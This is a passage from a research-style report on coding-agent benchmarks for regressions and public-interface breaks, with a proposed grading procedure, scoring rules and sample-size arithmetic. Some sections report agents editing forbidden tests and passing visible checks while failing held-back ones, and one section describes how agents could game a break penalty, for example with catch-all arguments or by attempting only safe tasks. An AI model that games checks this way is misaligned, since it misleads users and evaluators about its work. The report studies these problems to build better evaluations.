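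| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

The risk in any single request was much lower. In the models' first attempts at the chains, about 2.5% of requests (1,403 of 55,545) caused a regression. A benchmark with one request per task would need hundreds of tasks to measure such a low rate accurately, but the risk becomes substantial over 20 requests.

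The agent software can also affect how often a model causes regressions. On a sample of 58 chains, GLM-5.3-Flash caused regressions in 26% of attempts with the benchmark's simple standard software, and in 36% to 62% with three alternatives that offer more tools. None of the alternatives helped any of the four models tested complete more chains.

### Agents mostly break their own earlier work

A language model classified 1,329 of the failed requests as mainly regressions. An existing hidden test had failed in 1,251 of these, and in 1,111 of those (89%) the tests came from an earlier request in the same chain. Only the project's original tests broke in 126. The agents mostly broke behaviour that they had added themselves, in a conversation they no longer had access to.

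One likely reason is that agents can see and run the project's original tests, but not the hidden tests for their earlier requests. In an additional experiment that supports this explanation, Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for earlier requests in the repository, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 succeeded at the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often. The visible tests exposed regressions, but they also revealed names and conventions that later hidden tests required.

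In one chain, GPT-5.6 Sol had to change some decorators (Python functions that modify other functions) so that users could combine several of them. It searched the project's history for compatibility requirements and found that the latest commit had introduced the decorators. It concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve and redesigned them. Two tests then failed, both from request 8, in which the agent itself had added the decorators.

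The agent's reasoning has some merit. If the maintainers hadn't released the decorators yet, few outside users could have depended on them, and semantic versioning would allow the redesign. But the user had asked for the original behaviour and had no reason to expect it to disappear. Comparing the code just before and after the patch could reveal the break if the redesign changed a signature.

Agents rarely noticed such problems on their own. They ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but the request's hidden tests failed almost as often when the agent's last tests had passed (8.3% of cases) as they did overall (8.6%). Agents later repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that broke or failed during a chain, depending on the model.

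Unrepaired mistakes also made later requests harder. Cuadron and Gupta had three models retry requests that followed a mistake, this time starting from the developers' correct code. The failure rate fell by 9 percentage points for Claude Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, although the difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance.

In BOBA-Bench, models scored only about one point lower, on average, when building on agent-written code that had passed all the hidden tests than when building on the developers' code. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* reports a larger gap for four older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose success rates on follow-up tasks were 1 to 13 points lower when the existing code came from an agent. The gap may be smaller in BOBA-Bench because its newer models write better code, or because requiring the code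 to pass every hidden test removed the worst of it.

Most BOBA-Bench projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start and 46 GitHub stars, so many probably have few dependent projects. The classification of failures is approximate, because two models that classified the same failures in an earlier version of the benchmark chose the same label just 55% of the time. A second model ran the code for the doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

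### Outside feedback helps and also causes breaks

In a further test, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent after each failed request that verification had failed, without giving details, and allowed it one chance to repair the code. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models.

The share of attempts with a regression also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Both can rise because completion depends only on the final code, whereas a regression counts even if the agent repairs it later. The feedback indicated that something was wrong but not what, so the agent had to guess at changes to working code. Feedback meant to help an agent complete a missing feature can therefore put existing behaviour at risk, and a benchmark that reported only completed chains would show only the improvement.

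Agents repaired a quarter to a half of their missed requests when the feedback message named the failing test, compared with a tenth to a third when it didn't. An interface comparison could provide similar detail, for example that `parse` no longer has a `tz` parameter, but Cuadron and Gupta didn't test this.

Any automatic check would raise some false alarms. To measure their effect, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains and rejected some correct submissions at random. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half cancelled most of the benefit of the feedback. In about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds, the code still passed afterwards. A check with occasional false alarms could therefore be useful as feedback, even if it isn't accurate enough to decide whether a patch passes.

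Asking another model to review the code was a poor substitute for running tests. The reviewers judged correct and incorrect implementations by all ten models, and could write and run their own tests, but were right only 53% of the time. The four Claude models, both GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The reviewers were much less accurate than the model judges that Aggarwal and Hu used to find overly strict tests, so a judge's accuracy on one task does not predict its accuracy on another.

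### Comparing the results

The headline rates differ widely, largely because they count different things:

| Measurement | Unit | What counts as a break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDev pull requests | One file in one commit | A definition changes in one of 17 ways | 3.45% for agents |
| TensorBench | One task | An existing test fails | 16% for Claude Opus 4.7, 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| SWE-CI | Up to 20 rounds | A passing test fails in any round | More than 75% for most models |
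| BOBA-Bench | 20 requests | A passing test fails after any request | 23% to 43% |

SWE-Milestone isn't in the table because its precision measure doesn't translate into a share of patches with a break.

The AIDev figure covers names and signatures, whereas the benchmarks mostly detect changes in behaviour, so a patch can easily count as a break under one measure but not the other.

The number of regression tests strongly affects a benchmark's results. A typical BOBA-Bench request has about 50 tests, many for recently added features, while a SWE-Milestone task has thousands, so the same careless patch is more likely to fail a test in SWE-Milestone. SWE-CI and BOBA-Bench both follow long sequences of work, but agents in SWE-CI couldn't run tests, and most of its models were older. These differences could explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks' results.

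Newer models usually break less in these benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on 4.6 in TensorBench. In BOBA-Bench, the share of attempts with a regression fell with each release across the four Claude models, from 42.4% for Opus 4.8 to 22.9% for Opus 5.5. SWE-Milestone and BOBA-Bench both found that agents leave many breaks unrepaired and that later work suffers as a result.

The rankings agree less well with the study of pull requests. Claude Opus models had the fewest regressions in SWE-CI and BOBA-Bench, but Claude Code had the highest rate of interface breaks among the five agents in AIDev, at 5.10%, and OpenAI Codex had the lowest, at 2.62%. Developers may have given Claude Code more refactoring to do. An agent may also keep tests passing while changing signatures freely, because few tests depend on parameter names. Running both kinds of check on the same patches would settle the question,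 but nobody has done so.

The benchmarks also lack a human baseline. In BOBA-Bench, the human developers' code passes every hidden test because Cuadron and Gupta kept only chains in which it did. Readers therefore can't tell from a regression rate of 2.5% per request whether agents are more careless than people, who also break tests while they work and usually fix them before anyone else sees the code.

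The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, all from September 2026 and tested only in BOBA-Bench. None of the studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The most recent results for Google's models are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in TensorBench and SWE-Milestone.

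## Adding interface checks to a benchmark and scoring them

After studying pull requests, Ferdous and colleagues called on researchers to add breaking-change analysis to benchmarks such as SWE-bench. As of 5 December 2026, no published benchmark appears to compare public interfaces before and after an agent's patch, or to run the tests of outside projects that depend on the patched library, though three come close.

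*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 tasks that each need changes in at least two linked repositories. For example, a new feature in a PHP library from Sentry, an error-tracking service, also required updates to two repositories that depend on the library. An agent solves a task only if the target and regression tests pass in every repository that needed changes. The agent can also edit up to 20 neighbouring repositories, but their tests don't count, so breaking one of them doesn't affect the score.

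*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers wrote for Cognition, the company behind the Devin agent. One of the grading criteria is "regression safety", which a patch meets if a chosen command finishes without an error. A maintainer could use an interface comparison as that command. Lu and colleagues don't mention anyone doing so, and the tasks are private, so readers can't check.

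*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) comes closest in wording. It has a language model write a grading list for each task. The model is instructed to include items that protect the public interface unless the task requires a change, and to consider whether old signatures remain valid. But this method runs no code, and the model reviewers in BOBA-Bench were right only 53% of the time even though they could run tests.

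The procedure below is therefore a design. Other researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but nobody has published results from the whole.

### The procedure

1. Choose about ten libraries that have a public interface and enough dependent projects that build and pass their tests.
2. For each task, record which names and documented behaviour are public before any agent starts work.
3. Run the library's whole test suite and the dependents' tests several times on the unpatched code. Drop every test that doesn't pass each time.
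4. Decide which breaks the task allows.
5. Give the task to the agent, restore the original test files after it finishes, and apply its patch to a fresh copy of the library.
6. Run the target tests, the rest of the library's tests, an interface comparison and the dependents' tests.
7. Subtract the allowed breaks.
8. Rerun each remaining test failure with the old and the patched library. Keep it only if the test consistently passes with the old one and fails with the patched one.
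9. Group the remaining failures by cause and label each break as collateral or undecided.

Step 1 is hard because each SWE-bench task starts from a different commit. A dependent that works with the date library at version 2.4.1 may not work with a commit from three years earlier. If many tasks came from a short period of each library's history, those tasks could share one set of dependents.

Step 2 has to come before the agent's work because the agent can edit the evidence. In the date library, the agent changed both the behaviour of `parse` and its documentation, which now says that `parse` returns `None` for bad input. A grader that read only the new documentation would find nothing wrong. An agent could also remove a function's name from `__all__` before deleting the function.

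The baseline in step 3 needs the same commands and environment as the final run, because differences can cause false failures. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) took patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted and replayed the tests that the agents had run while working. The replay failed for 450 of 2,945 patches (15%), most often because of problems such as running SymPy's tests with a different program from the one the agent had used. Leftover files can also cause false failures, so the benchmark should start every run from a clean copy.

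In step 6, one missing name can look like dozens of regressions, because if a test file imports a function that doesn't exist, Python can't load the file and every test in it fails. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark in which agents upgrade Python packages through a series of releases, supplies a stand-in for the missing function so that the file's other tests can run, and logs the function's name. Some logged names will belong to new functions that the agent named differently, but any that existed before the patch are removals that an interface comparison should also report.

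Grouping failures by cause in step 9 prevents a similar distortion. If renaming `tz` makes 40 tests fail in ten projects, the benchmark should record one break that affected ten projects.

### Calibrating with patches whose effects are known

Before grading any agent, the benchmark's designers need to measure how often the checks raise false alarms and how often they miss real breaks, using patches with known effects. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates agent-written tests this way. A good set of tests must fail on the original faulty code and on patches known to be wrong, and pass with the reference patch and other correct patches.

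For interface checks, the unpatched code should pass everything except the target tests. The date library would give these results, using the tests and the two dependent projects from earlier:

| Patch | Target test | Rest of the library's tests | Griffe | Dependents' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Fails | Pass | No report | Pass |
| Reference patch | Passes | Pass | No report | Pass |
| Reference patch, with `tz` renamed | Passes | Pass | Reports `tz` | Project one fails |
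| Reference patch, with None for bad input | Passes | `test_bad_input` fails | No report | Pass |
| Reference patch, but rejecting dates with spaces around them | Passes | Pass | No report | Pass |

The empty patch measures noise because it changes nothing, so any break reported for it must come from a flaky test, an unstable environment or a faulty tool.

If the benchmark allows every break that the reference patch causes, the patch will have no collateral breaks by definition, even if its author was careless. Checking the reference patch tests the allowance only if someone has set the allowed breaks independently of the patch, for example in a written list. Even then, a reported break may be genuine, so a person has to read it before calling it a false alarm.

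A better test for false alarms is a correct patch that differs from the reference. FrontierCode's task authors had to write one for each task, and if it failed, they treated the grading as too rigid. Wang and colleagues also relaxed some overly rigid tests in WideSWE. One test required a TypeError whose message contained particular words. They kept the TypeError requirement, since callers might handle that exception, and dropped the wording. They confirmed that the revised tests still rejected the old code and accepted the reference solution.

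Each of the last three rows of the table has one break planted in an otherwise correct patch. Planting one break at a time shows which checks catch it. A set of planted breaks should include many behavioural ones, which made up about two thirds of the npm breaks counted earlier. A set of mostly deleted functions would make interface comparison look much better than it is. The break involving spaces is useful because all the checks miss it.

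Planted breaks may still be easier or harder to detect than the ones agents cause, so real regressions can supplement them. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes a system that finds a commit that introduced a regression and the later commit that fixed it, then tries to run the later tests on the earlier code. An agent works out how to run the old project, and a separate program replays the final experiment to confirm the result. The 571 breaking updates in *BUMP* are another source, but each had already made a dependent's build or tests fail, so they would overstate how many breaks dependents' tests catch.

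The two error rates also allow a correction to the results. Suppose the checks catch 60% of the planted breaks and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless patches, and that they flag 8% of an agent's patches. If *t* is the true share of patches with a break, then:

0.08 = 0.60*t* + 0.02(1 − *t*)

Solving this gives *t* = 0.06 / 0.58, or about 10%. The estimate assumes that agents' breaks are as easy to detect as the planted ones.

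Even a 2% false-alarm rate matters a lot when breaks are rare. If 35 of 1,000 patches contain a break, the checks would catch 21 of them and wrongly flag about 19 of the other 965. Nearly half of the flags would be wrong, so someone should read each flagged patch before the benchmark counts it as a break. Confirming a low false-alarm rate also takes many harmless patches. Even if 300 in a row raise no alarm, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

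Calibration has to continue after release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. In 43% of these, something outside the task had changed, such as a package version or a website. Models that audited the benchmark often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, so Buchanan and colleagues rely on rerunning the reference solution to detect it. A benchmark with fifty dependents per library has many more outside packages to keep unchanged. Rerunning the empty and reference patches every few months would reveal most of the outside changes that affect grading.

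### What the three checks cost

Running all the library's tests requires little preparation, because the tests already exist and the containers can run them. Comparing interfaces with a tool such as Roseau takes only seconds per library, and most of the preparation is deciding which names are public.

Dependents are the expensive part, since most candidate projects turn out to be unusable. Running the usable ones takes much less time than a Crater run, but it adds up. Suppose that a benchmark has 500 tasks, uses 50 dependents for each, and needs two minutes to run one dependent's tests:

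| Work | Test runs | Machine time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three baseline runs, done once | 75,000 | 2,500 hours |
| One agent's patches | 25,000 | 833 hours |

At an assumed 20 cents per machine-hour, the baseline costs $500 and each agent about $170, before reruns. For comparison, Deng and colleagues put the cost of one full SWE-Milestone evaluation with a frontier model at about $500. Testing dependents is therefore affordable for a research group, even if the two-minute assumption is several times too low.

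The benchmark can reduce this work by running dependents' tests only for patches that pass the target tests, and by running only those that reach the edited functions. Selecting tests by the functions they reach is risky for dependents that reach the code indirectly.

People's time could cost more than computing. The FrontierCode maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, but that included writing the task and its detailed quality criteria. Reviewing flagged patches takes much less time. If an agent solves 400 tasks and the checks flag 8% of its patches, someone has to read 32 patches, which takes about eight hours at 15 minutes each.

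### Four ways to score breaks

The simplest rule is a gate, which counts a patch as solved only if it passes the target tests and causes no collateral break. FrontierCode uses a gate for its most important criteria, called blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches receive a weighted score for quality. *FrontierRefactor* (2026), which tests whether agents can make existing code faster, also reports a graded score but uses only a strict pass or fail to certify a result.

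A gate matches what users want, since a fix that breaks their program is of little use to them. But a single false alarm makes the agent fail the whole task, and the final score doesn't show why tasks failed. An agent with a gated score of 76% could have solved 76% of the tasks without breaking anything, or solved 95% and broken something in a fifth of those.

A separate break rate among solved tasks distinguishes those two agents. The benchmark would report, for example, that an agent solved 400 of 500 tasks and caused collateral breaks in 20 of the 400, a break rate of 5%. Comparisons of break rates can mislead, because a weak agent may have solved only the easy tasks, which give it fewer chances to break anything. Researchers can reduce this problem by also comparing the agents on the tasks that both solved.

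Another option is to weight each break by the share of dependents it affects. Renaming a parameter that 20 of 50 projects use would then count more than removing a function that none of them use, which is closer to the harm users experience. However, the weights depend on which projects are in the sample, which excludes private code, and a break that the dependents' tests don't detect has a weight of zero. The number of affected dependents is therefore more useful as a description of each break than as the basis of the main score.

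SWE-Milestone counts tests instead of breaks. Its precision measures how many of the changes in test results were improvements:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

Here, "fixed" is the number of target tests that the patch made pass, and "broken" is the number of regression tests that it made fail. The added 1 avoids dividing by zero when a patch changes no results. A patch that fixes 17 tests and breaks 3 gets 18/21 = 0.86. One that fixes 2 and breaks 3 gets 3/6 = 0.50. Even if the three breaks are identical, they lower the score far more in the second task because it has fewer target tests.

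The formula is equally sensitive to the number of regression tests. If an agent fixes 17 tests and removes a function with 50 tests, its precision is 18/68 = 0.26. If the removed function has no tests, precision is 18/18 = 1, no matter how many outside projects call it. A benchmark could replace the count of broken tests with a count of separate collateral breaks from all three checks, so that removing the untested function would also lower precision.

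SWE-Chain uses the same idea without the added 1, and it adds up the tests from all the steps in a series before dividing, which gives large tasks more influence. For the two patches above, this gives 19 fixed and 6 broken tests, or 19/25 = 0.76, while the average of SWE-Milestone's two values is 0.68. SWE-Chain also counts a regression only in the step where the test stops passing, so an old failure doesn't lower precision again at every later step.

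SWE-Chain's results show how much import errors can affect such a score. When a patch caused errors that stopped tests from loading or running, the agent got one chance to repair them. For Claude Opus 4.7, this raised precision from 67.4% to 80.6%, but the share of required tests it fixed rose only from 58.3% to 60.8%.

### Why an empty patch must not score well

An agent that submits nothing never breaks anything. By SWE-Milestone's formula, its precision is (0 + 1) / (0 + 0 + 1) = 1, the best possible value. Deng and colleagues prevent this from helping by combining precision with recall, the share of target tests fixed, in a harmonic mean:

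score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The empty patch has a recall of 0, so its score is 0. An ordinary average would have given it 0.5.

Ranking agents by preserved behaviour alone would put Gemini 3.8 Flash first in WideSWE, even though it solved the fewest tasks. With Gemini, all regression tests passed in 95.9% of repositories, but it solved only 10.8% of the tasks and none of the 60 that asked for a new feature. In about half of its failures, it identified a necessary change but never delivered it. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved 42.5% of the tasks, and all regression tests passed in 91.0% of repositories.

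TensorBench's only tests of a new feature are the ones the agent writes, so an empty patch would pass whenever the existing tests pass. Yan and Kjolstad therefore audit the results for patches that make no substantive change to the code.

Sometimes an empty patch is correct, for example when the reported bug no longer exists. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) measures how often agents leave the code unchanged and reports this separately from how often they resolve issues. It treats a patch as empty if it changes only comments, documentation or tests. An interface benchmark could include some such tasks, but counting them in the break rate would make that rate harder to interpret.

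For the date library, the scoring rules give these results:

| Patch | Gate | Break rate among solved tasks | Dependents whose tests fail | Precision | SWE-Milestone score |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Empty | Fails | Not counted | 0 of 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Corrects the week calculation | Passes | No break | 0 of 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Also renames `tz` | Fails | Break | 1 of 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Corrects weeks and returns None for bad input | Fails | Break | 0 of 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

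SWE-Milestone's formula gives the renamed parameter full marks because no library test uses it, and the dependents rule gives the None result no weight because project two's tests don't detect it. The gate and the break rate count both breaks if the benchmark combines the results of all three checks.

The most informative report would therefore give the share of tasks solved, the share of solved tasks with a collateral break, and the share of tasks solved without one. The last figure is the gated score and would be the natural choice for ranking agents. Benchmark designers could calculate it twice, once counting undecided breaks as allowed and once counting them as collateral, to show how much these breaks affect the score.

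### How many patches a comparison needs

Breaks are rare enough that a small benchmark can easily rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent's true break rate is 3.5% and another's is 7.4%, roughly the rates that Ferdous and colleagues found for agents and people. A common standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) while accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If the two sets of patches are independent, the number needed from each agent is approximately:

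*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Filling in the rates gives:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0338 + 0.0685) / 0.039² ≈ 530

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which is nearly enough if every patch counts, with about a 78% chance of detecting the difference. But if the benchmark measures breaks only among solved tasks, two agents that each solve 80% contribute 400 patches each, and the chance drops to about 68%. Getting 530 solved tasks from each agent would take about 660 tasks. The 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro would suffice at that success rate, but OpenAI estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, and removing them would leave only about 510 tasks.

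Smaller benchmarks can detect only large differences between agents. With 150 patches per agent, the number of tasks in FrontierCode, a benchmark could reliably distinguish a break rate of 3.5% only from a rate of about 12% or more. Distinguishing 3.5% from 5% would take about 2,800 patches per agent.

The 3.5% and 7.4% are also rates per file and commit, whereas a benchmark would normally count whole patches. The study's rates per pull request are 11.3% and 21.2%, for which the same formula gives about 215 patches per agent. A benchmark would use different tasks and a different definition of a break, so neither pair of rates can be used as a forecast for it.

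Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because some tasks are likely to make any agent break an interface. The comparison then depends on the tasks where only one agent broke something. If the agent with the 3.5% break rate broke something only in tasks where the other did too, about 200 shared tasks would be enough. If the agents' breaks were unrelated, the number would stay near 530.

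Running each agent several times on every task, as FrontierCode does, also makes the estimates less variable. But five attempts at one task give less information than one attempt at each of five tasks, because an agent often repeats the same mistake. Treating all the attempts as independent would overstate the certainty of the estimates.

### How agents could avoid flagged edits

Developers train and tune agents to do well on benchmarks, so a penalty for breaks could encourage code that avoids the penalty without helping anyone. For example, an agent that wants the clearer name `timezone` could write this:

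```python
def parse(text, timezone=None, **options):
    timezone = timezone or options.get("tz")
    ...
```

Old calls still work, whether they pass the time zone by name or by position, but the bug fix didn't require `**options`. Because `**options` accepts any argument name, a misspelling such as `parse(field, timezon="UTC")` no longer causes an error, and the function ignores the time zone. Later interface comparisons would also cover less, because the declaration no longer lists everything the function accepts.

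An agent could also copy a function instead of changing it, leaving the maintainers with two versions to keep correct. Or it could keep a feature behind a new option when the task was to remove it. Target tests can catch the second problem if they check that the feature is gone, but they usually can't detect duplicated code.

The benchmark could record how many lines and public names each patch adds and compare those figures with several accepted solutions. FrontierCode sets limits on changed lines, code growth and which files an agent may edit. Strict limits would be a mistake here because a proper deprecation also adds code. For example, the version of `parse` that accepts both names and warns about the old one is much better for users than a plain rename, but it is longer.

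If the checks flagged every deleted helper function, agents would learn to leave dead code behind. An interface benchmark can avoid this by comparing only the names that outside code is supposed to use. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which has agents repeatedly extend their own programs, similarly specifies only each program's external behavior and leaves its internal design to the agent.

Agents could also lower their break rate by attempting only safe tasks. Ranking them by the gated score removes most of the benefit, because leaving a task unsolved lowers that score as much as breaking an interface does.

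### Whether to tell agents the compatibility policy

An agent's developers may reasonably object to a requirement that appears only in the grading. Buchanan and colleagues found such a case in a Terminal-Bench task about making a database query faster. The grader required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, but this wasn't in the instructions. The researchers fixed the task by adding the requirement to the instructions.

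Keeping existing calls working is a more ordinary expectation, and a careful developer fixing the week calculation would do it without being reminded. But policies vary between projects. One may promise stability to thousands of users, while another is at version 0.3 and changes its interface every month. An agent can't always tell from the code which policy applies.

The benchmark should therefore run every task in two conditions. In the first, the agent gets only the issue and the repository. In the second, it also gets a short statement of the policy:

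> Other projects use this library's public functions. Keep their existing calls working unless the issue asks for a change.

The statement shouldn't list the particular breaks the task allows, since that would reveal part of the solution. Both conditions need the same grading, and each attempt should start in a new conversation.

Comparing the conditions would help explain why agents break interfaces. If an agent's break rate fell from 8% to 3%, it could evidently preserve interfaces but didn't always do so by default, and users could get much of the benefit by adding two sentences to their instructions. If the rate stayed near 8%, the agent probably didn't recognise which edits were breaking. Detecting a fall from 8% to 3% would take about 320 patches per condition by the formula above, or fewer with pairing. Researchers should also check whether the policy lowers the share of tasks solved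 or makes patches longer, since an agent might avoid necessary changes or add compatibility code everywhere.

Agents don't always follow instructions, as the forbidden test edits in RepoRescue showed. Without those edits, the four Claude Code systems repaired only 20% to 24% of the Python projects. When Lin and colleagues blocked test edits during the work, one of the four, using Kimi K2.5, repaired 41.5%, so it could evidently find more real repairs when it couldn't edit the tests. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports a pilot study of written limits on agents' work and counts edits to protected parts of a project separately from whether the patch succeeds. Recording policy violations separately in the same way would show whether an agent that knew the policy ignored it or misjudged what would break.

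A third condition could let the agent run the interface comparison while it works, as many maintainers do. The benchmark should then keep the dependents' tests hidden, because a check that guides the agent's work is no longer independent evidence of the result. Wu and colleagues discuss a study of agents' patches that had passed generated tests. Of these patches, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed the evaluation tests that the researchers had held back.
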